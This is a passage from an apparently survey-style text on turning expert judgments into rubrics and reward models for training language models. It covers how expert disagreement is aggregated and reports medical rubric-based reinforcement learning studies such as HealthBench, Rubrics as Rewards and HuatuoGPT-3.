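Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues at Scale AI (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training to catch flaws and strengths that the original rubric omits. At each step, a model compares eight answers from the model in training with eight from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight new weighted criteria for that question. In one example, about a test for carbon dioxide, the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn the points, but comparing them shows that one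 adds an irrelevant fact and the other usefully explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

On expert-written questions in science and mathematics, adding these criteria to the experts' own rubrics raised the score from 39.2 to 41.5, measured on new questions with rubrics written only by people. Criteria drawn from single answers raised it nearly as much, to 40.9. On AlpacaEval, a test of everyday requests, the share of answers preferred to a standard model's rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, compared with 48.1% for criteria drawn from single answers. A model, not a person, compares the answers and decides which differences matter and how much, so the new criteria do not come directly from the experts. Rezaei and colleagues describe the method as a step towards the true criteria rather than a complete recovery of them.

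### Deriving criteria from graded examples

Experts have more control over the result if they explain some of their verdicts. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried this at the investment company Vanguard, with a model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts looked at about 100 rewritten questions and graded each one 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the documents it found answered the question. They also explained their grades in terms of four qualities, which became the rubric:

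| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 35% |
| Keeps important names, numbers and dates | 25% |
| Makes the query more specific | 25% |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 15% |

A model judge scores each quality from 0 to 2. Before training, the team checked that the judge's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones and ranked them as the experts had. This was a limited test, because the grades the team had set aside for it came from the same sample of rewrites.

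The team then combined the rubric with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. On 9,000 test questions, the trained model found it among the top three results 74.0% of the time. Training with the automatic measure alone gave 71.9%, no better than searching with the user's original question. Changing the rubric's share of the reward from 15% to 45% made almost no difference. The test questions came from a public collection and covered general knowledge, not finance, so the study shows that a little expert judgment can improve search but not that the rubric captured much specialised knowledge. Bansal and colleagues warn that any blind spot in the experts' judgments can spread to everything the model learns from the rubric.

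### Whether the criteria are the expert's own

A set of criteria can predict an expert's choices without being the set the expert used. Even when the criteria are right, a few choices don't determine the exact weights. For example, a rubric might give weight p to the position of the instruction, w to the warning signs and t to the temperature advice, with the weights adding up to 1. If A meets only the first criterion and B meets only the other two, the choice of A implies that p > w + t, so p must be more than 0.5 but could be 0.51 or 0.98.

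Further choices narrow the range of possible weights and can rule out all of them. For a four-year-old with a mild fever, the physician may prefer a reply that gives warning signs and temperature advice to one that opens with an instruction to go tonight. That implies w + t > p, which contradicts the first choice. The physician's two choices are consistent because the right order depends on the child's age, but fixed weights can't express that dependence. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to 80 evaluators, using between one and eight choices from each. The method can detect when no weights fit, and the study concludes that weights that do fit still need testing on new judgments.

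Reading a rubric isn't a reliable way to judge it either, at least for models. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. It chose the original 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics themselves, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version.

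The full method in *Rubrics on Trial* tests each criterion twice. For the criterion "says 'tonight' in the opening sentences", a model would first write a reply that meets it, then move the instruction further down, changing as little else as possible. Next, the model would write the best reply it can that opens some other way, perhaps with a sentence of reassurance, and edit that reply to put the instruction first. The criterion is kept only if the version that meets it wins both times. The second test matters because the edited reply in the first test could lose just because the editing was clumsy. *Rubrics on Trial* uses a model to pick the winners, but a physician could pick them instead, which would test the criterion against the physician's own judgment.

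Experts might also recognise their own criteria. In a 1989 study by Barry Reilly and Michael Doherty, students judged how desirable various people would be as roommates, and the researchers inferred each student's weights from those judgments. Many students could pick out their own weights from a list that included other students' weights. Including the other students' weights matters because Johansson's participants readily accepted choices that weren't theirs. A physician shown only one rubric may approve it just because it seems plausible, so picking it out from rubrics derived from other physicians' choices is better evidence that it is their own.

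## What happens when experts disagree

Two physicians with different rubrics in mind will sometimes prefer different replies to the same parent. A developer has to combine their judgments before training, and the best way to do that depends on why they disagree.

Suppose a parent writes at 11 pm that a four-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C, is drinking slightly less than usual and seems alert. The rule that settled the ten-week-old's case applies only to babies under three months. Ten physicians read two replies. The first, "Home", tells the parent to watch the baby overnight, lists the signs that call for emergency care and says to phone the doctor in the morning. The second, "Tonight", says that a doctor should see the baby now. Six physicians choose Home and four choose Tonight.

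### Error, missing information and professional views

Some of the votes may be mistakes. A tired physician could misread "four months" as "four weeks" and so choose Tonight. Experts also contradict themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. On borderline cases, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Removing a few careless raters may not help much, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied gradually from rater to rater, with no separate group of bad ones.

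Other votes may differ because the message leaves something out. The parent didn't mention whether the baby was vaccinated that day, which could explain the fever, or how far away the hospital is. Each physician has to guess. If the parent supplied these facts, some of the ten might change their votes.

The rest of the disagreement would remain even if the physicians all had the same facts about this baby and read them correctly, because they differ on how many unnecessary night-time visits are worth making to catch one serious infection early.

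*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found differences of this last kind among three psychiatrists. The psychiatrists separately rated 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health, using eight five-point scales for qualities such as empathy and correctness. They had first held a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, but only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. They disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD.

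The psychiatrists disagreed most over how clearly a reply stated the limits of AI. One gave 92% of the replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and the average of 3 matches neither standard.

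Three people can't represent a profession. Nobody rated a reply twice, so we can't tell from the study how much of the remaining disagreement was inconsistency. But the strict psychiatrist's rule fits the ratings so closely that error is unlikely to explain that gap. Missing information also contributed to the disagreement. One psychiatrist said of imagining the person behind a message, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

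### Six votes against four in each format

If all ten physicians write demonstrations, six replies will recommend staying at home and four will recommend going in. Supervised fine-tuning lowers its loss by matching these frequencies, so the model learns to give each piece of advice about as often as the physicians did. This preserves the split, but two parents whose babies are in the same condition can get opposite advice by chance. The demonstrations don't show that the physicians were weighing the same risk differently, unless the physicians wrote that down. If the developer pays for only one demonstration per question, the model is trained on one physician's view, with no sign that others would disagree.

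A rubric written by one physician reflects that physician's view, so it has a 60% chance of rewarding Home and a 40% chance of rewarding Tonight. A panel could instead keep only the criteria that all ten accept, such as naming the signs that call for emergency care. Both replies could then get full marks, and the rubric would no longer address what the parent most needs to know.

Averaging experts' rubric weights doesn't resolve their disagreement. If six physicians give "advises care at home tonight" +10 points and four give it −10, the average is +2. That weight would make the criterion an optional extra on PRBench's scale, although all ten physicians consider the matter critical.

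With pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model turns the six-to-four vote into a score gap of log(6/4), or 0.41. The gap would be the same if every physician had been undecided and leaned slightly towards Home. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the preference for Home. With a penalty strength β of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would choose Home over Tonight 98% of the time. Many developers discard the split even earlier by recording only the majority's choice.

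### Pooled choices as an election

When there are more than two answers, pooling the experts' choices can produce a winner that most of them rejected. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem as "hidden context", which means anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data the reward model receives, such as which physician made each choice. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such choices ranks the answers by Borda count, which is the average share of votes an answer wins against the other answers.

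Suppose the physicians also consider a third reply, "Ambulance", which tells the parent to call an ambulance immediately. The six who favour Home rank the replies Home, Tonight, Ambulance. The other four think a doctor must see the baby and would rather overreact than wait, so they rank the replies Tonight, Ambulance, Home.

| Reply | Votes against Home | Votes against Tonight | Votes against Ambulance | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
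| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Tonight | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** | **1.55** |
| Ambulance | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Tonight gets the highest score, although six of the ten physicians prefer Home to Tonight. The fitted scores imply that only 42% would choose Home over Tonight.

At the best fit, no small change to a score can reduce the loss. This is true only when each answer's predicted average share of votes equals its actual share. For example, the scores predict that Tonight gets 58% of the votes against Home and 82% against Ambulance, which average to its actual 70%. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted share, so an answer with a larger actual share must have a higher score.

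The theorem assumes that votes are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often and each answer has its own score. A real reward model has to generalise from a few votes on each question, so it follows the rule only approximately. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the central equation before Bradley and Terry did.

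In the example, the result depends on Ambulance, a reply that nobody ranked first. Without it, Home wins by six votes to four. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that near-copies cause a similar problem, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer and the number of versions can change the scores. The rule also rewards dishonest voting. If the six physicians who favour Home falsely ranked Ambulance above Tonight, Home would win.

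Home would also win if the developer took a majority vote on each pair before training. This amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. Tonight is everyone's first or second choice, while four physicians rank Home last, so Tonight might be the better compromise. However, developers who pool choices rarely decide on a voting rule deliberately.

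Neither rule accounts for how much the outcome matters to each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications and learns from their choices. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although a minority of its users may need it to afford university. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone.

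Disagreement caused by error is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if random noise affects every answer in the same way, the learned scores rank the answers by their average value. With enough votes, occasional misreadings would mostly cancel out, but lasting differences of professional opinion would not.

### Disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench has the largest published set of physicians' judgments for studying expert disagreement. Physicians wrote criteria and also judged whether models' replies met them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

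The analysis divided the variation in the judgments among three sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The first figure means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Discarding the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The second figure arises because some criteria were met much more often than others. But differences between criteria explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

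Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the unexplained part to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency from one occasion to the next. This overstates the disagreement, because their model had no separate term for the case. Some replies plainly meet a criterion and others plainly don't, and these differences also end up in the unexplained part. As a rough calculation, if two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60% of it comes from physicians judging the same case differently.

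Missing information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

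Real medical uncertainty had no effect on disagreement, possibly because physicians can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty even when they don't know the answer. Consistent with this, criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest rate of disagreement (19%). Criteria about asking for more context had the highest (30%), so developers could reduce some disagreement by adding the missing facts to their test cases. The gain would be limited, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

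The main limit of the data is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. Two physicians drawn at random from the ten in the example would disagree 53% of the time, so the question would look settled in the other 47% of draws. If only one of the ten dissented, two physicians would still disagree 20% of the time. A single disagreement therefore doesn't show whether experts are evenly split or one of them holds an unusual opinion. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data also don't show whether a physician's judgment reflects a stable view or inconsistency.

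The 2.4% figure and the large, consistent differences among the three psychiatrists come from different tasks. The HealthBench physicians answered yes-or-no questions about criteria that other physicians had already agreed on, while the psychiatrists used broad scales and had to decide for themselves what a good reply was. Much of the difference in professional views may have disappeared from HealthBench when physicians chose the criteria.

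### What filtering for agreement removes

This analysis uses HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians jointly approved for common situations such as emergencies, not the criteria written for single conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the consensus version of the test includes 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations.

*RubricsTree* (2026), which uses this version to train a health assistant, calls the consensus criteria unambiguous and says they make a reliable reward. They are probably more reliable than one physician's criteria. But although physicians had agreed on what a reply should do, they disagreed in 26% of cases on whether a reply met the criteria about emergency referrals.

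Filtering can remove most of a rubric. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) started with 14,450 criteria for financial reports and kept only those on which three model judges agreed for all ten reports on a question. About a quarter survived. A criterion can fail this test because it is poorly worded, but also because it requires judgment.

Even without a formal filter, rubrics tend to avoid disputed questions. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a related test, with medical guidelines. Only nine covered questions where the guidelines noted a lack of consensus or evidence. Another 28 contradicted the guidelines, so expert approval doesn't guarantee that a criterion is correct.

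Disagreement among experts can disappear when their pairwise choices are turned into a rubric. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Chinese company Ant Group, three physicians chose between two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. The team then had a model draft a rubric to fit the majority's choice. Two physicians reviewed the rubric, and the team revised it until both approved. The finished rubric can look equally authoritative whether the original vote was unanimous or split.

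If three of the ten physicians in the example were chosen at random, there would be a one-in-three chance that most of them favored Tonight, the minority view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, argues that majority labels make models overconfident on disputed cases, but it also acknowledges that a two-to-one split may only mean that one person misread the text.

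Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared ways of handling disagreement by training models on the results. They recruited 1,095 members of the public, not experts, in the US and Germany to rate the toxicity of answers to questions related to gender. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers. The team trained seven models with each version of the data and measured how far toxicity fell:

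| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| All individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

The last result may be poor mainly because the filter left so little data. Averages did much better than majority votes, and that comparison is fairer because both give one label per answer. An average keeps some information about how divided the raters were, which a majority vote discards.

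Some experiments favour consensus. *ConRub-Med* (2026) merged medical rubrics from several models, and two experts judged the merged criteria more clinically relevant than those from a single model. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) improved training with rubrics by ignoring answers on which model judges strongly disagreed and giving more weight to confident judges. Models wrote the rubrics in the first experiment and gave the scores in the second, so the disagreement may have been mostly error. Filtering is easier to justify in that case than when experienced physicians disagree for good reasons.

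### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to keep every expert's judgment with an anonymous label for the expert. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did this for questions about psychiatric practice, such as whether to admit a patient against their will. Eight experts rated each of five answers from 0 to 100, and each question received 11.5 sets of ratings on average. The team kept questions with low agreement because discarding them might have removed the ambiguous cases it wanted to study.

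To combine the ratings, the team extended the Bradley-Terry model with two numbers for each expert *a*:

P(i preferred to j by a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(γₐ + αₐ(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here β is the quality of an answer, α measures how sharply the expert distinguishes between answers, and γ is an adjustment for the expert's rating habits. The model can therefore allow for an expert who rates most answers about the same. But the values of β are the same for all the experts, so the formula can't properly represent two groups that prefer opposite answers. The individual ratings are still needed for that.

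Another approach gives each answer a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe each answer by a mean μ and a spread σ, and predict choices with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ gives the area under a standard normal curve to the left of a value. An answer that divides the experts should get a large σ, which warns the developer to look more closely. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers fully, since doubling every μ and σ leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the problem of undetermined values by adding rough quality labels to the comparisons.

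A bell curve also represents two opposing groups poorly, because it peaks at a middle opinion that nobody may hold. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined data in which several people judged the same answers and found that their opinions often formed clusters. Its reward model can produce a distribution with several peaks, and did so more often for answers that divided people more strongly.

A third option is to train several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) chooses and weights them so that the weighted share of models scoring an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For the four-month-old, one model with a weight of 0.6 could score Home higher, and another with a weight of 0.4 could score Tonight higher. This pair would match a 60% preference for Home exactly, while a single reward model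 that always picks Home treats that preference as 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.16. The paper tested ensembles on four datasets, three with people's preferences and one with preferences based on models' scores. Ensembles of two to four reward models often matched the preferences better than any single reward model of this kind could, and the benefit levelled off at about six models.

The developer still has to decide what to tell the parent. The 2025 study by Halpern and colleagues suggests showing several answers, choosing one to suit the user, or picking one at random in proportion to the weights. Random choice may suit story writing, but here it would again lead to opposite advice for identical babies. A better reply might explain what the choice depends on, for example by telling the parent to go tonight if the baby has fewer wet nappies than usual.

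Reward models that match the vote totals may not correspond to real schools of thought. If physicians split six to four on two questions, the same four might have dissented both times, or a different four each time. Without labels showing who cast each vote, we can't tell which happened, and many combinations of views can produce the same totals. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about users who each provide only one comparison. Labels that link each expert's votes across questions help identify groups with consistent views.

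Experts could also state their clinical philosophy before they start rating, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, so that each rating is recorded with the philosophy behind it. A developer could then write a separate rubric for each philosophy and choose the one that suits the service, such as a crisis line. Jafari and colleagues haven't tested whether training this way produces better replies.

When no outcome is available to show which experts were right, their differing judgments can be combined into a training target. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose hospital outcome is an unreliable guide to whether they could have recovered. Several experts estimate the chance of recovery, and the model learns to predict the average. The average reflects the experts' uncertainty, but it can be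 the same whether all of them are unsure or half are nearly certain of recovery and half are nearly certain of the opposite.

### When safety needs one standard

A parent can't both stay at home and go to hospital, and a service can't justify giving some users dangerous advice on the grounds that some experts would agree with it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should set a minimum standard that no one's preferences can override, and notes that leading proposals for representing diverse values also include some limits. Halpern and colleagues (2025) likewise allow that people may share one standard for safety even when they differ on other matters.

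Experts can sometimes reach such a standard by making the criteria more specific. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write safety criteria for replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement, although psychosis was among the topics that most divided Jafari's three psychiatrists. The raters were not specialists, so their agreement shows that the criteria were clear, but not that most clinicians would endorse them.

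Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would resolve the psychiatrists' differences. They warn that it could produce agreement through social pressure, or force one psychiatrist to give up a defensible position. Their objection is strongest when a developer presents the resulting standard as what all experts believe. A developer can still openly adopt a standard as policy, just as hospitals require staff to follow a protocol that some would have written differently.

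A vote is a poor way to choose that policy because it doesn't weigh the possible harms. Six of the ten physicians chose Home, but an unnecessary trip would lose the family a night's sleep, while a missed infection could kill the baby. A guideline based on what happened to many similar babies would be better evidence than the physicians' preferences. Where no such guideline exists, the difference in possible harm may justify following the four who chose Tonight. Jafari and colleagues similarly suggest that strong disagreement among experts should make a system act more cautiously or pass the case to a person. The system can do this only if its developer has kept the individual votes.

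## Training with rubrics in medicine and science

Whatever standard a developer chooses, training has to apply it to far more answers than a panel of physicians could read. A model judge with a rubric can do this. Gunjal and colleagues tested this approach in medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The paper also compares rubrics with other ways of using expert judgment on the same questions.

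### One training run, step by step

The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters. One of the roughly 20,000 medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer applies a standard formula, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient.

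Before training, GPT-4o read the question and the reference answer and wrote a rubric with seven criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, Qwen2.5-7B writes 16 answers to the question and GPT-4o-mini, the judge, marks each of them. Suppose one answer works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq, while another recommends 150 mEq and says nothing else:

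| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
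| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Avoids giving the full amount without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **2.4/5.3 = 0.45** | **1.9/5.3 = 0.36** |

The dangerous answer scores higher than the safe one. A stricter judge could reverse the order by giving no credit for the steps, since that criterion also mentions reducing the dose.

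The training program then compares the 16 rewards with one another. Gunjal and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If the rewards average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the full-dose answer has an advantage of +0.5 and the partial-dose answer −0.4. The update makes each token of the first answer more probable and each token of the second less probable. It can't treat the correct arithmetic differently from the dangerous dose, because the whole answer has a single reward. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The full run took 300 updates on one computer with eight graphics chips.

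### Fixed weights and overall marks

Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted sum in the table with a single overall mark from the judge. A judge giving an overall mark can treat the 780 mEq dose as disqualifying. Under GPT-4o's instructions for writing rubrics, an answer is invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but in the weighted sum such a miss lowers the score by only 1.0 out of 5.3. The judge might still overlook the danger, since its instructions are only to consider the criteria together and to mark down answers that violate several.

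Overall marks produced the best results across two tests, HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights "brittle" but did not test why they did worse. Poorly chosen weights may not be the main reason, since in a separate experiment a model trained with rubrics that had no importance labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, against 37.2% with the labels. This fits Dawes's finding that equal weights predict about as well as carefully chosen ones. Overall marks may help more by letting the judge consider how the parts of an answer fit together, as surgeons do when they give a global rating.

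The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. Criteria written for each question worked better than four general criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness, applied to every question. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. When an answer gets only an overall mark, a developer can't see which criteria it failed.

### Expert answers and physicians' rubrics compared

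HealthBench made a more direct comparison possible, because it contains physicians' criteria and, for most conversations, an answer that clinicians have approved. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in six ways on about 3,500 of the conversations, then tested each version on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
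| Judge's mark for how an answer compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that saw the reference answer | 35.9% |

Three of these methods use expert answers. The model gained least from imitating them, more when the judge graded against them, and most when another model turned them into rubric criteria. A likely reason is that a rubric, unlike imitation, gives credit for any wording that makes the same points.

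Much of the improvement required no expert. Using a rubric from a model that saw no reference answer raised the score by 8.1 points over using a judge with no rubric, and giving the rubric writer the reference answer added another 3.9. Even rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model as small as the one being trained, led to a score of 31.9%. In the same experiment, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to 34.2%, almost the same as the physicians' rubrics. A model that already knows some medicine can apparently list much of what a good answer needs, and a judge does better with that list.

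In another test, the team paired about 3,000 clinician-approved answers with versions that a model had deliberately made worse, for instance by removing a safety warning. Judge models of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric than without one, and did best when the rubric's writer had seen a reference answer. Small judges gained most, so a rubric can partly replace expertise that the judge lacks.

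In the table, the scores for model-written and physician-written rubrics differ by only 1.1 points. That gap may be chance, because a nearly identical run with model-written rubrics scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%, so the table doesn't show that models write better rubrics than physicians. It does suggest that an expert can contribute nearly as much by writing one good answer as by writing the criteria, provided a capable model converts the answer into a rubric.

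All six scores also come from a test graded with rubrics, which favors a model trained to cover a list of points, even if the list came from a different question. Physicians' own unaided replies score poorly on HealthBench, so a model fine-tuned to imitate them perfectly would score just as badly, regardless of what patients thought of its answers.

None of the six methods trained a reward model on experts' choices between answers, so the comparison also leaves out pairwise judgments. GPT-4o-mini gave the overall marks without a rubric, so that method's low score is weak evidence about what a model could learn from physicians' overall preferences. The trained model was also small, and larger models may already have learned most of what the rubrics list.

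### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026 together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The original HealthBench covers conversations about health in general, whereas the new test consists of requests from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the test, describes 525 cases, each with its own rubric developed by physicians. The cases cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, physicians wrote the conversations, and OpenAI used several levels of physician scoring and filtered the data. Physicians' judgment therefore shapes the test, but a model, GPT-5.4, marks the answers.

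The new test also subtracts points for length, which the original formula ignores. If *s* is the rubric score and ℓ is the number of characters in the answer, the adjusted score is

s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000)

An answer of 5,000 characters loses about 0.09, and one of 500 characters gains about 0.04. This discourages padding, but the gain for a short answer would rarely make up for missing several criteria. In the example of the ten-week-old with a fever, the long reply B scored 0.41 higher than the short reply A on the four-item rubric. B would have to be about 14,000 characters longer than A to lose that lead.

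The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. Models had also outscored physicians on the original HealthBench. OpenAI built the test and sells the product, and if it followed its own scoring rules, GPT-5.4 graded both its own answers and the physicians'. The result shows that the model covers more of the criteria physicians list, but not that physicians would choose its answers over a colleague's.

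### Rubric scores and exam scores

Medical exam answers can be checked without rubrics because each question has one correct option. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards for correct exam answers and rewards based on rubrics, and measured what each contributed. The team, based mainly at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, took 10,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from existing collections. It also used GPT-5 Chat to turn 10,000 published case reports into open-ended tasks with rubrics of up to eight criteria.

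One of these tasks is to write a letter referring a 28-year-old woman to a surgeon for a swollen artery in her arm. Her doctors put off a scan that requires an injected dye because her kidneys work poorly. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining this delay and deducts 10 for inventing medical history. The details come from a real case that physicians wrote up, but no physician wrote the criteria.

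The team trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with answer keys only, with rubrics only, and with both:

| Reward | HealthBench (rubrics) | Medbullets (exam) | MMLU-Pro, medical part (exam) | MedXpertQA (exam) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 22.1 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
| Answer keys only | 24.2 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 24.8 |
| Rubrics only | 63.7 | 44.8 | 67.0 | 12.5 |
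| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 24.9 |

Each reward mainly improved scores on the kind of test it resembled. Training with answer keys more than doubled the Medbullets score but added only two points on HealthBench. Training with rubrics nearly tripled the HealthBench score but barely changed the score on MedXpertQA, the hardest exam. A large gain on HealthBench can therefore come with little gain in the knowledge and reasoning that exams measure, and better exam results don't confirm that a model has become better at writing to patients or colleagues.

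The same pattern appears at a larger scale. A 27-billion-parameter version, trained on more data, scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, up from 33.3 for the model it started from. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5. On MedXpertQA, the 27-billion-parameter version rose only from 40.8 to 48.1, while GPT-6 Astra scored 64.4. A much smaller model can apparently learn to include what rubrics reward before it catches up in medical knowledge.

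The experiments also tested the value of worked solutions, which were answers written by GPT-5 Chat. The smaller model scored 30.4 on HealthBench after imitating them, although GPT-5 Chat itself scored 51.9. Reinforcement learning alone reached 59.8, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning reached 63.6. Chen and colleagues did slightly better, at 65.4, by using the worked solutions only temporarily. For each question, their program compares GPT-5 Chat's answer with eight answers from the model in training and uses it only if it earns a higher reward than all eight. The program therefore uses fewer worked solutions as the model improves. When it kept all of them to the end, the final score was 52.7, close to GPT-5 Chat's own. Worked solutions seem most useful while the model in training is still worse than the model that wrote them.

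A senior medical student checked 130 of the rubrics and rejected four. A doctor judged whether answers met 200 criteria, and the small judge used in training agreed with the doctor moderately well (a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the judge used in testing). These checks covered only rubrics and verdicts on single criteria, so they don't show whether doctors would prefer the trained model's answers as a whole.

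### Rubrics that change during training

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) changed both the rubric and how the judge gives credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether this differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still gives it credit.

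To prevent this, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails, and a language model rewords unclear criteria. For example, it could change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of stronger models.

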